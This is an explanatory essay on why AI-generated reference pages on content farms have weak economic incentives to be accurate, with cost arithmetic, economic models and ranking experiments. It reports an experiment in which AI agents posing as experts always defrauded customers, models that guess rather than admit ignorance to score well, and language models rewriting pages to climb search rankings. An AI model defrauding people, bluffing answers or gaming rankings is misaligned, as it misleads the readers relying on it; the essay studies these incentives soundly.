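# The economics of AI-generated reference sites and their incentives to be wrong

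## How a machine-written reference page earns money

A content farm is a site, or a group of sites, that publishes pages in bulk to attract visits it can make money from. Many of these are reference pages, which answer a lookup question: a definition, a glossary entry, a how-to guide, an explainer. Before 2022, content farms paid people small sums to write them. An owner can now use a language model instead, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Text produced wholly or mostly by such a model is called machine-written text. A machine-written page costs almost nothing to produce but much more to check, and a reader who has to look something up is poorly equipped to notice a mistake.

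In January 2024, Heddwen Newton, an English teacher who writes a newsletter on language change, received an automatic alert for an article on "lrtsjerk", supposedly a fashion for deliberate misspelling online. Google returned about 2,460 results for the word. Her post, English in Progress' *lrtsjerk*, collects seven incompatible definitions from them, including a full-body workout with a Finnish name, a software application and a group of online bullies. One site called it a magical land and was no more specific after 1,753 words. Newton found no sign that people use the word. She found nothing on Reddit and, on X, only links to similar articles.

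She thinks the owners feed long lists of search queries, including typing errors, to a language model and publish whatever comes out. In a follow-up on English in Progress, she concedes that she has no proof of this, or even that the articles are machine-written. But when she mistyped the word herself, as "lrstjerk", Google found nothing, which suggests that the sites were working from a common list. A later English in Progress post, *AI ghost words*, gives another example, "oridzin" (8,480 results), which is a substance in apple peel on one site and a South African gin on another.

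### From the search to the payment

When somebody types "lrtsjerk meaning" into a search engine, the engine searches its stored copy of much of the web for pages that match the words. It ranks them using signals such as how many other sites link to a page and how often people click on it. The content farm has to compete with dictionaries for a common word, but it may have no competition for a rare or garbled one. A site with thousands of such entries can cover its costs with one or two visits to each.

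When the person clicks, the page loads with empty spaces for advertisements. Programmatic advertising fills them within a fraction of a second. Code on the page sends out a request describing the space and the visitor, advertisers' software bids, and the winner's advertisement appears. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the measurement firm DoubleVerify counted 834 million such requests from low-quality AI pages of every kind in September 2026, up from 184 million in January.

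Advertisers often do not know which sites their money goes to. In 2023 Gizmodo described a survey by NewsGuard, which sells tools for judging online accuracy. The survey found advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 junk news sites. The brands had bid for an audience, and an automated system had chosen the sites.

The payment then splits. Taylor (2023), in *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*, sets out the shares for AdSense, Google's advertising network for sites of all sizes. When an advertiser buys through Google Ads, that service keeps about 15% on average, and the site receives 80% of the rest:

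0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

So about 68 cents of each dollar reach the site's owner. In the same announcement, Google moved AdSense from paying mainly for clicks on advertisements to paying each time one appears. The owner therefore earns the money as soon as the reader arrives, before the reader can judge the answer.

An AI answer is a reply that a search engine or chatbot composes from web pages and shows above or in place of links. It can end this path before the click. The software retrieves pages, passes them to a language model and, as *GEOHunter* (2026) describes, returns a single text that lists some of them as references. A reader who is satisfied with that text never loads the pages behind it or sees their ads. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that about half of the 61,212 page addresses cited by Google's AI answers over 40 days carried visible advertisements.

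### Other income

Some sites earn commissions by linking to shops. Each link carries a tag that identifies the site, and the shop pays the site's owner a share of the sale if the reader buys something. How-to guides suit this well because they can recommend the tools for the job.

A site can earn money from paid links even if nobody reads it, because search engines count links and other site owners will pay for them. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of sites whose informational prose is mostly machine-written, found 32 that looked identical and ran neither advertisements nor commission links. All 32 linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their own search rankings. The sites were blogs on lifestyle, jewellery or science, and their content seems to have been there to hold the links.

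An owner can also sell the whole site once it has a record of steady visits, which is one of Newton's guesses about lrtsjerk. Buyers exist, but the best-documented one bought legitimate news sites and turned them into content farms (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*).

Few of these businesses depend on readers coming back, so most owners lose little by disappointing them. A study by He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of machine-dominant sites, compared with 8.6% of other sites. The sample includes sites for plumbers and clinics as well as content farms, but the gap held within every category.

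### What one page costs and brings in

The marginal cost of a page is the cost of producing one more of them. The checking cost is the cost of verifying its claims before publication. Revenue per thousand visits is what the site earns from advertising for every thousand visits. If a page draws *v* visits over its life, revenue per thousand visits is *R*, and the marginal cost is *c*, the page makes

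profit = *v* × *R* / 1000 − *c*

Checking adds a further cost *k*. On advertising income alone it pays only if the checked page attracts enough additional visits, Δ*v*, or enough additional revenue per visit, to cover that cost. In the simpler case where *R* stays the same, the condition is

Δ*v* × *R* / 1000 > *k*

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses an illustrative range of roughly $9 to $31 in revenue per thousand page views. At those rates, a page with a hundred visits earns about one to three dollars, which pays for a few minutes of a competent person's time. Checking the page will bring extra visits only if readers or search engines can tell a checked page from an unchecked one. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) similarly argues that content farms produce machine-written articles at negligible marginal cost and that no economic signal separates these articles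 from human journalism.

### Why the reader cannot tell

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a shirt by inspecting it in the shop and a meal by eating it, but cannot judge a credence good even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repair work as their standard example. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) write that the key feature of credence goods is that consumers do not know which quality they need.

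Readers rarely notice a mistake in a definition. Most people who could judge the definition would not have looked it up, and reading it doesn't lead to any event that would expose the mistake. Someone can misunderstand a legal term for years this way.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Readers can check a second page, and they can partly test a how-to guide by following it. They also pay nothing, so they can't be overcharged as car owners can. They still face what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment, where the customer needs the careful product and gets the cheap one. In their model, the market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can verify what they received or that a liability rule protects them from a cheap, inadequate treatment. Readers of a free glossary will rarely have either safeguard.

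### What counts as wrong

*New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on errors by AI systems, counts any content that contradicts the best available evidence as misinformation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This includes outdated content, such as a guide that gives last year's tax threshold.

It fits two other kinds of error less well. An unverifiable claim has no source, and even a diligent checker can find nothing to confirm or refute it. An invented claim describes something that does not exist, as all seven definitions of lrtsjerk do, and there may be no evidence against it because nobody has had reason to write about the thing before. On the same pages, a fact-checker who counts only false claims will report a lower error rate than one who counts all four kinds of error.

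Invented claims can also gain apparent support. Search Engine Journal published an account of Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, describing an update to Google's ranking system that never took place. Both of its citations led to machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. In *The AI Slop Loop*, an essay about the incident, lilyraynyc offers a working theory that one machine-written article includes a made-up detail, automated sites copy it, and after a few rounds the detail has citations. Readers who check a claim against a second page may then be reading a copy of the first.

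### Why language models write plausible errors

A language model first learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this alone produces errors, even if every training text is true. The paper compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, and proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Obscure terms, which are the ones people look up, are presumably more like birthdays than like spelling.

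OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, because a model can decline to answer. Later training could teach it to do so, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for its predecessor.

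The wording of the request matters too. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones ("entermolecule chemistry", for example) and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. It then asked six small, openly available models about them. The models treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A program that turns a list of queries into glossary entries always asks the second kind of question. The rate over all questions ranged from 7.3% to 73.3% between models, so the owner's choice of model also makes a large difference. When Newton asked ChatGPT about lrtsjerk, it replied that this was "not a recognised term".

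### Why ranking does not catch them

A search engine could in theory rank such pages lower, but its usual signals, links and clicks, don't measure truth. A link shows that somebody chose to link, and SAPE's customers pay for links. An essay in Communications of the ACM warned early on that language models would make it cheap to produce sites that push one another up the rankings, and that content farm operators would not care about the errors. A reader who accepts a false definition and leaves satisfied produces the same click record as one who found a true definition. Newton noticed that two invented entries for "klerp" ranked above academic articles on the real Korle Lagoon Ecological Restoration Project.

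Google prohibits what it calls scaled content abuse, which *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) defines as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether AI or people write them. The rule depends on the owner's purpose and on whether the pages help users, so it doesn't cover a false page by a well-meaning author who publishes slowly.

### How AI detectors work

Most attempts to count machine-written pages rely on an AI detector, software that estimates whether a text is machine-written, not whether it is true. Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan use, runs a passage through language models and measures how predictable its words are relative to the words the models would themselves predict. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable and gets a lower score. The user picks a cut-off score. A human text below it is a false positive, and a machine-written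 text above it is a false negative. Lowering the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On one set of test texts, cutting false positives from 5% to 1% raised false negatives from 20% to 27%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when most of the web is human-written. If 50 of 1,000 sites are machine-dominant, a detector that catches all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 produces nine or ten false alarms, so about one flag in six is wrong. He and Govindan's system flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because that text appears so often in language models' training data that it is highly predictable to them.

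False negatives are a growing problem. Detectors do very well on unedited machine text, but *SlopShape* (2026) calls word-level detection unreliable once someone rewords the text. Newer models also write less predictably. He and Govindan generated 67 sites with a Wix AI website builder that the company had overhauled in September 2026, and their detection system missed all of them. They identified all 67 with Pangram, a commercial detector, at more than 300 times the cost.

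## Economic models of when accuracy pays

The charge that content farms profit from being wrong mixes three claims. The first is that nothing rewards checking, so an owner earns as much from a false page as from a true one. The second is that answering pays even when no answer is known. Without an invented definition of "lrtsjerk", for example, the owner would have no page and no income from it. The third is that a particular false answer can pay better than the truth, as when a guide earns a commission on a tool the reader does not need.

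Making checking cheap enough will get an owner who is merely indifferent to the truth to check pages, but an owner who stands to lose income by finding out the truth will not check them even for free.

### The arithmetic of one page

With prices from the second half of 2026, one can calculate how many visits a page needs to cover the cost of generating it, and how many extra visits accuracy must bring to cover the cost of checking it.

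Companies that run language models charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model. At those prices, an entry of 1,100 words, or about 1,500 tokens, costs roughly 1.6 cents to write from 500 tokens of instructions. The same entry costs less than a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the series, and 8 cents with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive. Two cents per entry is a reasonable round figure, though a model that reasons at length before writing can use several times as many tokens.

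These prices both rise and fall. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of the cheapest model in its previous series by about 80%. In August the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the peak-hour price of its cheap model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens written, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Even at DeepSeek's new price, writing the entry costs a fifth of a cent.

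Revenue is harder to estimate. Google's *AdSense revenue* gives no standard rate because earnings depend on the subject, the visitors' location and the ad layout. ReadyWebs' *Display Ad Networks Compared* puts AdSense at $2 to $10 per thousand page views for typical content sites. WeForAds' *Latest Guides* quotes $4 to $10 for its own ad network and $2.50 to $7 for a rival's. These are weak sources, and WeForAds has a product to sell, but $5 falls within all three ranges. It is lower than the illustrative $9 to $31 in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. When someone looks up one word and leaves, one visit is one page view.

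An automated check can cost about 10 cents. OpenAI charges 1 cent per web search, so five searches cost 5 cents. Having GPT-6 Sol read 20,000 tokens of search results adds 4 cents, and a 1,000-token verdict adds 1 cent. Assuming twenty minutes of work at $30 an hour, a human check costs $10, though some pages would need far longer.

At $5 per thousand visits, each visit brings in half a cent, so four visits cover the cost of generating the page. It takes 20 extra visits to cover the automated check and 2,000 to cover the human check.

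| Revenue per thousand visits | Visits that repay a 2-cent page | Extra visits that repay a 10-cent automated check | Extra visits that repay a $10 human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 |
| $5 | 4 | 20 | 2,000 |
| $10 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |

Suppose an unchecked page would draw 500 visits over its life and so earn $2.50. A human check would cover its cost only if accuracy multiplied the page's traffic by five, while an automated check would need a rise of just 4%. On a page with 50,000 visits, a 4% rise would cover the cost of the human check too. Owners therefore have more reason to check popular pages than obscure ones, where language models make the most mistakes.

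A site of ten thousand entries costs $200 to generate, $1,000 to check by machine and $100,000 to check by hand. At 500 visits per entry, the site earns $25,000.

Most checks will also find nothing to correct. If one page in five is wrong, each corrected page has to bring in enough extra visits to pay for all five checks, which is 100 visits for automated checks and 10,000 for human ones. The claim that nothing rewards checking is therefore strong for human checks on ordinary reference pages. For automated checks, it depends on whether search engines and readers favor accurate pages even slightly, which ranking experiments can test more directly than arithmetic.

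An owner can also raise revenue per visit more easily by adding another advertisement. Playwire's *State of Publisher Ad Revenue 2026* (2026), a report from a company that manages advertising for publishers, covers 8.8 billion visits. Revenue per visit had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of advertisements per page and of −0.03 with the length of the visit. Longer visits therefore did not tend to earn these sites more money. This is weak evidence about whether quality pays, because Playwire lists no measure of accuracy and a good definition takes only seconds to read.

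### Questions without answers, and answers that sell

Now suppose the page defines a word nobody uses. The owner pays 10 cents for an automated check, learns that the word does not exist and drops the page, losing $2.48 in profit as well as the 10 cents. Even a free check would leave the owner worse off. The owner is in the same position as a language model taking a test that gives no points for "I don't know".

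In principle, the owner could publish a page explaining that the word seems to be a typing error, and would earn as much from advertisements per visit as with an invented definition. But fewer people may click on a search result that says the word has no meaning than on one that offers a definition.

Commissions can turn the owner's indifference into a preference for the false answer. A repair guide might tell readers to replace a part when cleaning it would do. If 1% of its 500 readers buy the part and each sale earns a $3 commission, the bad advice brings in $15, six times the page's advertising revenue. The owner would lose that money by correcting the guide. Darby and Karni's mechanic has the same motive, because the same business diagnoses the fault and sells the repair.

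Paid links usually give a site's owner a weaker incentive to publish falsehoods. Customers of a link network such as SAPE want a link, and the text around it can be true or false. The owner gains from a particular falsehood only if the customer is also buying praise.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) provides some experimental evidence on sellers of this kind. It had AI agents play the experts and the customers in credence-goods markets. The AI experts always defrauded their customers unless the experimenters had explicitly built in concern for other people. In one-off dealings between AI agents, only liability for inadequate treatment solved the problem. When no rule restrained the experts, markets between humans did much better than markets between AI agents. The experiment supports the claim that a false answer can be profitable, but only for experts who charge for a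 service. It did not measure how often the owners of free websites face such a choice.

### Truth and falsehood in competition

How many extra visits accuracy brings depends on what rival pages offer, so the page-level arithmetic alone can't determine it. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) includes this competition in a model of news.

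Producers in the model choose how many true and how many false items to make, and earn income in proportion to the time people spend on those items. A false item costs only a fraction θ of what a true one costs to make. A share ω of consumers are informed, meaning they recognize false items without effort and spend no time on them. The rest cannot tell true items from false ones and spread their time over both.

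Call the income that one more true item earns from informed consumers *A*, and the income that any item earns from uninformed consumers *B*. A true item earns *A* + *B* and a false item earns *B*. Producers will make both kinds only if both earn the same per dollar of cost:

*A* + *B* = *B* / θ

If the left side is larger, producers switch to true items. The informed consumers then have more true items to divide their time among, and *A* falls. If the right side is larger, producers switch to false items, true ones become scarce and *A* rises. The mix settles where the two sides are equal, and the share of false items among new ones is then

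P = 1 − [ (ω v_I / ((1 − ω) v_U)) × θ / (1 − θ) ]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here v_I and v_U are the values that informed and uninformed consumers place on new information. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, sets how much people's total reading time grows when there is more to read. If the term in square brackets is 1 or more, producers make only true items.

When v_I and v_U are equal, falsehood disappears if ω + θ is at least 1, for example when 70% of consumers can spot it and it costs at least 30% as much as the truth. The share of false items rises quickly as the sum falls below 1. With ω and σ both at 0.5, that share is zero when θ is 0.5, 56% when θ is 0.4 and 82% when θ is 0.3.

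The balance between *A* and *B* is equivalent to the page-level test, because it makes the extra income from informed readers equal to the extra cost of producing a true page. If a page costs 2 cents unchecked and 12 cents with an automated check, and every unchecked page counts as false, then θ is 2/12, or about 0.17. With ω and σ still at 0.5, 96% of new pages are false. Competition reduces the visits each page gets until the last unchecked page gets only four, just enough to cover its cost. The last checked page gets 24, including 20 from informed readers.

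If a human check costs $10, θ falls to 0.002 and the model predicts that practically every new page is false. That prediction is clearly wrong, since many people still publish accurate reference pages on the web.

In the model, when chatbots and search engines keep some of the audience, income from true and false items falls in the same proportion, so producers make fewer of both and P does not change.

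### How well the model fits reference pages

The model supports the claim that nothing rewards checking, except that informed consumers do, though there may be too few of them. It is less useful for the other two claims. Every false item in the model has a true counterpart that someone could have produced at a higher cost, so the model can't represent a word that has no meaning. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that a producer's ideological or strategic gains from a falsehood could be added to the profit function as a sum of money. Commissions could be added in the same way, but they do not work out what would follow.

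The biggest mismatch is that the cheap item in the model is a lie, while on a content farm it is an unchecked page, which is often right. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not consider this case, but their equations can accommodate it. Suppose that a share *a* of unchecked pages are right and that informed readers recognize those as well. An unchecked page then earns *aA* + *B*, and the same balance implies that nobody checks anything once *a* reaches θ.

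With the 10-cent check, θ is 0.17. If a language model gets 90% of its entries right, its accuracy is far above θ, so no owner checks. The share of false pages is then 10%, the model's error rate, instead of 96%. On subjects where the language model is nearly always wrong, the original result still holds.

Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, asks whether a model of news applies to knowledge at all. News outlets make money from attention, whereas licences, subscriptions and grants fund much of science and research. News also goes out of date faster. Reference pages resemble both, since a definition can stay correct for decades, but a content farm makes money from attention, as a newspaper does.

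P is the false share of *new* items. In the simplest version of the model, the false share of everything in circulation moves slowly toward P as old items lapse. If a tenth of all reference pages lapse each year and new ones replace them, closing half the gap takes about seven years. New pages could therefore be mostly false while most pages in circulation are still sound. A sudden flood of new pages would close the gap faster.

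Li also proposes replacing the strict division into truth and lies with degrees of quality, and making the informed share depend on what it costs a reader to verify something. This second change would matter a good deal for lookups. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a model of scientific papers that are free to write and costly to read, gives a way to work it out. Let a reader gain *V* from using a right answer and lose *D* from using a wrong one. Verifying is never the best choice if it costs more than

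*V* × *D* / (*V* + *D*)

Above that cost, readers either trust the answer or ignore it. If a right definition is worth 10 cents to a reader and a wrong one does 10 cents of harm, the limit is 5 cents, or six seconds of the reader's time at $30 an hour. Very few people can verify a definition in six seconds. The limit would be far higher for a drug dose, so ω presumably varies greatly between subjects, and a single value for the whole web hides that variation.

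Comparing several pages may not help either. In the same model, AI-written papers on a question all give the same answer, and a summary gives whatever answer most papers give. If 80% of the careful papers are right and AI-written papers make up less than 37.5% of the total, the summary is right whatever the AI's answer. Above that share, the summary is right only when the AI is. Copying among web pages is less uniform than this, but a reader who counts agreeing pages runs the same risk.

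Li's most practical criticism is that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet put no realistic numbers into their model, which leaves readers unsure how large its effects are. Nobody has measured ω or σ for reference pages. The percentages above show how sensitive the mix is to costs, not how much of the web is false.

### Hidden quality and reputation

Bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains this with used cars. Buyers who cannot judge a particular car will pay only what an average one is worth. Owners of the best cars do not sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. In Akerlof's numerical example, this continues until no cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its seller.

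Low-quality reference pages can drive out better ones, just as low-quality used cars can. If advertisers pay $2.50 for any page's traffic, a page that costs $10.02 to produce leaves the market and one that costs 2 cents stays. A used-car market can then collapse as buyers lower their offers in response to declining quality, but readers of free pages have no price to lower. Advertisers pay for readers' attention whether or not the page is accurate, so a market for free definitions can continue with poor ones for as long as people keep clicking.

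Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, show how a market can escape Akerlof's problem without courts or inspectors. A seller with loyal customers charges somewhat more than good quality costs to produce. Cheating saves money once, but customers then leave and take the future profits with them. If good quality costs *h* per unit, poor quality costs *l* and the interest rate per period is *r*, the seller stays honest when the price is at least

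*h* + *r*(*h* − *l*)

Reputation keeps a seller honest only if customers find out about the cheating. Darby and Karni's credence goods are difficult because a customer who never learns of the fraud has no reason to leave. Consider a site that saves $1,000 a year by not checking its pages. If readers notice after a year, honesty pays as long as the site's reputation is worth more than $1,000. If they take ten years, the reputation has to be worth around $10,000, before any discounting. In Klein and Leffler's model, the seller must also have something to lose, such as years of spending on a brand. A content farm on a cheap web address has very little to lose, and its owner can open another one.

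Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out reputation but say in a footnote that adding it might be an important extension. They cite a field experiment by Campante and colleagues in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation reduced trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted sources. Li would treat reputation, like legal liability, as raising the effective cost of a lie, which moves θ closer to 1.

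There is some evidence that reputable publishers earn more per visit. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that People Inc., which owns the reference sites Investopedia and Verywell Health as well as *People* magazine, had digital revenue of $288.5 million and 1.61 billion visits to its main sites from July to September 2026. *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026) puts the share of that revenue that does not depend on visits at 43%. The rest comes to about $102 per thousand visits, twenty times the rate in the page-level example. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the visit count covers only 19 of the company's sites and one visit can include several pages.

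At $102 per thousand visits, about a hundred extra visits would pay for a $10 human check. Tim Quinn, People Inc.'s finance chief, thinks good content is becoming scarcer and that automated auctions pay a rising premium for it (Cross-Kovoor, 2026, *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow*). In the spring quarter, the company's income from those auctions rose even though visits fell by 22%.

Quinn was speaking for a company with a share price to support, and its digital advertising revenue fell by 8% in the next quarter. The figures also don't separate the effect of accuracy from that of a famous name, a wealthy audience or a good sales team. Still, they are evidence against the claim that nothing rewards quality. The reward seems to go to whole brands, and to come slowly. Checking one more definition does nothing visible for a brand, and an owner who plans to abandon the site in a year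 won't keep it long enough to benefit.

The reader of a glossary may never return, but a search engine deals with the site every day and can stop sending it visitors. The search engine is therefore like the repeat customer in Klein and Leffler's model, whose departure would hurt the seller. It can discipline the site this way only if it can recognize bad pages, or at least the sites that produce them.

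### If checking becomes cheap

In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model a platform, producers and consumers who can pay to verify what they read. In their model, as AI gets cheaper, the supply of low-quality content rises and welfare falls. Consumers also verify too little, because verification slightly improves the whole market but the consumer who does it isn't paid for that benefit.

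Much of this follows from Zhang and Zhang's assumption that AI can easily replace people in making low-quality content, but that high-quality content still needs human judgment. In the page-level example, halving the price of AI halves the cost of the unchecked 2-cent page but cuts the cost of the $10.02 page by only 0.1 percent. This is the asymmetry in their model, and it disappears if AI also does the checking, because the same price cut then halves the cost of both pages.

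If checking a page and generating it become cheaper by the same proportion, θ does not change in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. When half of all readers are informed, false pages disappear only if checking a page costs no more than generating it. Half of the 10-cent check is search fees, which cheaper language models do not reduce. An owner with a stored collection of reference works could avoid these fees. GPT-6 Luna can read 20,000 tokens and write a short verdict for a quarter of a cent. If GPT-6 Sol writes the page for 2 cents, θ is 0.89, and producers make only true pages even if just 11% of readers can tell true pages from false ones.

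So the prediction can reverse at current prices if the cheap check works, but the check may fail. A checking model with the same knowledge gaps as the writing model will approve its mistakes, and one that searches the web may find the same error copied on other sites.

Better writing models can lead to more false pages because they give owners less reason to check. Suppose again that a check costs a quarter of a cent and that some unchecked pages are right. If half of them are right, every owner in the economic model checks and no false pages remain. If 90% are right, *a* is larger than θ, so nobody checks and a tenth of the pages are false. The exact numbers depend on the assumed costs and on readers being able to spot every error, but in general, a check is worth less to the person paying for it when there are fewer mistakes to find.

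None of this applies to an owner who earns a commission from bad advice. Cheaper checking makes such an owner's site more accurate only if someone else, such as a search engine or a shop, does the checking and acts on the result.

### Paying for human work

A platform could also change what it pays for. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator can make something by hand at a cost, use AI at no cost, or make nothing. Without intervention, most creators use AI. Some topics fill up with AI content while others get too little, so consumers engage less and the platform earns less. The paper shows that the platform can raise its own profit by sharing some of its revenue with creators according to where their work falls among the topics. This encourages more valuable human work without requiring an AI detector.

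The model describes the mix of content but has no measure of accuracy. It assumes that consumers value any two items on the same topic equally, whether a person or an AI made them. It also assumes that creators who use AI get a random topic and cannot choose it. On a reference site, however, someone can choose every topic by giving a language model a list of search queries, so AI may cover topics there that it leaves uncovered in the model.

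Even so, the model shows why answering can pay where no answer is known. AI content costs nothing to make and always earns something, so making it is always better than making nothing. How much an item earns depends on the number of interested readers per item on its topic. At a typical setting, an item on a topic with four times the average number of readers per item earns twice the average amount. A misspelled word that people search for and nobody has defined is an extreme case of such a topic. A payment for filling gaps would go to whoever defined the word first, even if they made up the definition.

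## Experiments on writing for rank

Unless a page has a strong brand behind it, fact-checking it is profitable only if accuracy brings more visits, and visits depend largely on rank. Several research groups have run experiments in which people or language models revise texts to climb a ranking. The texts are mostly short and the contests small, so the numbers below don't describe the web as a whole. The researchers measure rank precisely but seldom check whether the texts are true.

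### Contests between students

Much of this work comes from Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues at the Technion, a university in Haifa. In *Information retrieval meets game theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) pointed out that existing theories of search left out how publishers compete by changing their pages in response to earlier rankings. To study this competition, they held a contest among 52 students in a course on search.

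Each student competed on three of 31 search queries, usually against four others, for eight rounds. Everyone started from the same relevant example and wrote up to 150 words of plain text. After each round, the students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. High ranks raised their course grades. The students did not know how the ranking program worked. It ranked texts by features such as how many of the query's words they contained and how varied their vocabulary was, but it did not measure whether they were true. The organizers penalized keyword stuffing and ranked duplicates last, but students could copy parts of other texts.

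Losing students gradually copied the winners. Raifer and colleagues followed texts that lost at least four rounds before winning one, and found that these became more like earlier winners on many features, whether their values had started higher or lower than the winners'. Such changes were so regular that a program with no knowledge of the ranking method could use them to predict correctly, for 87.8% of texts, whether the text would win the next round. Predicting that every text would lose would have been right 75.3% of the time.

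Game theory predicts this behavior, in which losing authors edge toward the winner and winners leave their texts alone. Suppose that texts lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by a single feature such as keyword density, and that authors believe the score rises to one peak and falls away on both sides. First place is worth 1, any other place is worth nothing, and changing a text reduces the payoff by a small amount that grows with the size of the change. If a text at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must lie above 0.3, so the losing author has no reason to move down. A small step toward 0.6 might be enough to win, and it reduces the payoff less than a jump past 0.6 would. An author who wants to limit regret, meaning the gap between the actual payoff and the best payoff possible for someone who knew the ranking method, therefore moves to the nearest text that could still be the peak.

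This payoff does not depend on accuracy, so copying a winner spreads its sentences whether they are accurate or invented. This fits lilyraynyc's theory of how a made-up detail acquires citations.

Students working for grades may not behave like website owners. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked at archived versions of real web pages and found changes like those in the student contests, but it had no direct evidence that the pages' authors wanted to rank for the queries it used.

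*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) made the students' task harder by having them improve one text's rank for several queries at once. This game may have no stable outcome. Students also found it harder to raise a text's rank when a neural network did the ranking than when a program built on hand-picked features did. A content farm can mostly avoid the difficulty of targeting several queries with one text, because it can afford to publish a separate page for each query.

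### Language models as contestants

Contests between students are slow to organize, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which language models play the publishers. They later published it as LEMSS. Four or five copies of a small open model, each with its own persona, competed on 30 queries for 30 rounds.

The models copied winners even more than students had in a similar contest, and their texts became more alike. When Google's Gemma 2 played all five publishers, only about half of the texts in a ranking were still distinct by the end. Changing the language model affected these results considerably, but changing the ranking method had little effect. If that holds outside the simulator, a search engine may have trouble preventing copying just by adjusting its ranking formula.

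Three crowd workers classed each top-ranked text as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. A fluent, relevant but false definition would count as valid on this scale. In contests matched to the students' contests, an average of 2.3 to 2.7 workers rated the models' texts valid, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' texts. In the five-player contests, the models' grades fell slightly over the rounds. Telling the models not to copy tended to lower both quality and relevance, perhaps because the winning texts had qualities worth copying.

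In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) address truth more directly by measuring how far an edited text departs from the original. They asked GPT-4o to raise a text's rank while keeping it very similar to the original. A separate program then checked, sentence by sentence, whether the original supported the edited text. A score of 1 means the original supports the edited text as well as it supports itself. The table gives the scores for the two most successful prompts.

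| Contest | Faithfulness of GPT-4o's edits | Faithfulness of students' edits |
|---|---|---|
| Past contest, feature-based ranking | 0.57 and 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Past contest, neural ranking | 0.62 and 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Live contest, neural ranking | 0.84 and 0.88 | 0.82 and 0.87 |

GPT-4o gained more places than the students in all three contests. It also added or changed more than they did in the two past contests, but this difference disappeared in the live one, where students unknowingly competed against it for three rounds.

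These faithfulness scores are not error rates, because a sentence that the earlier version does not support may still be true, and a faithful edit keeps any errors already on the page. To check for invented claims, Bardas and colleagues also compared each edited text with similar texts from earlier rounds. GPT-4o's texts agreed with them slightly less than the students' did in one past contest and slightly more in the other, so there is no consistent sign that it invented more than people did. The test is weak, however, because contestants copy one another. *RLRF* (2025), which trains publishing agents on feedback from the ranking program, uses the same faithfulness measure.

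Most research of this kind deliberately leaves out harmful editing. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), like earlier work on such contests, covers only changes that do not degrade a document's quality. This restriction suits the study of honest publishers, but it excludes site owners who are willing to publish invented definitions.

### CHASE: twenty rounds of rewriting

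*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, August 2026) uses a simulation to test whether the features that win a ranking still indicate quality once everyone imitates them. The texts came from six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. Each domain had 20 queries, with five to ten texts per query. The simulation ran for 20 rounds with five random seeds, which vary its chance elements. The web questions are the closest to lookups because they come from real Google searches.

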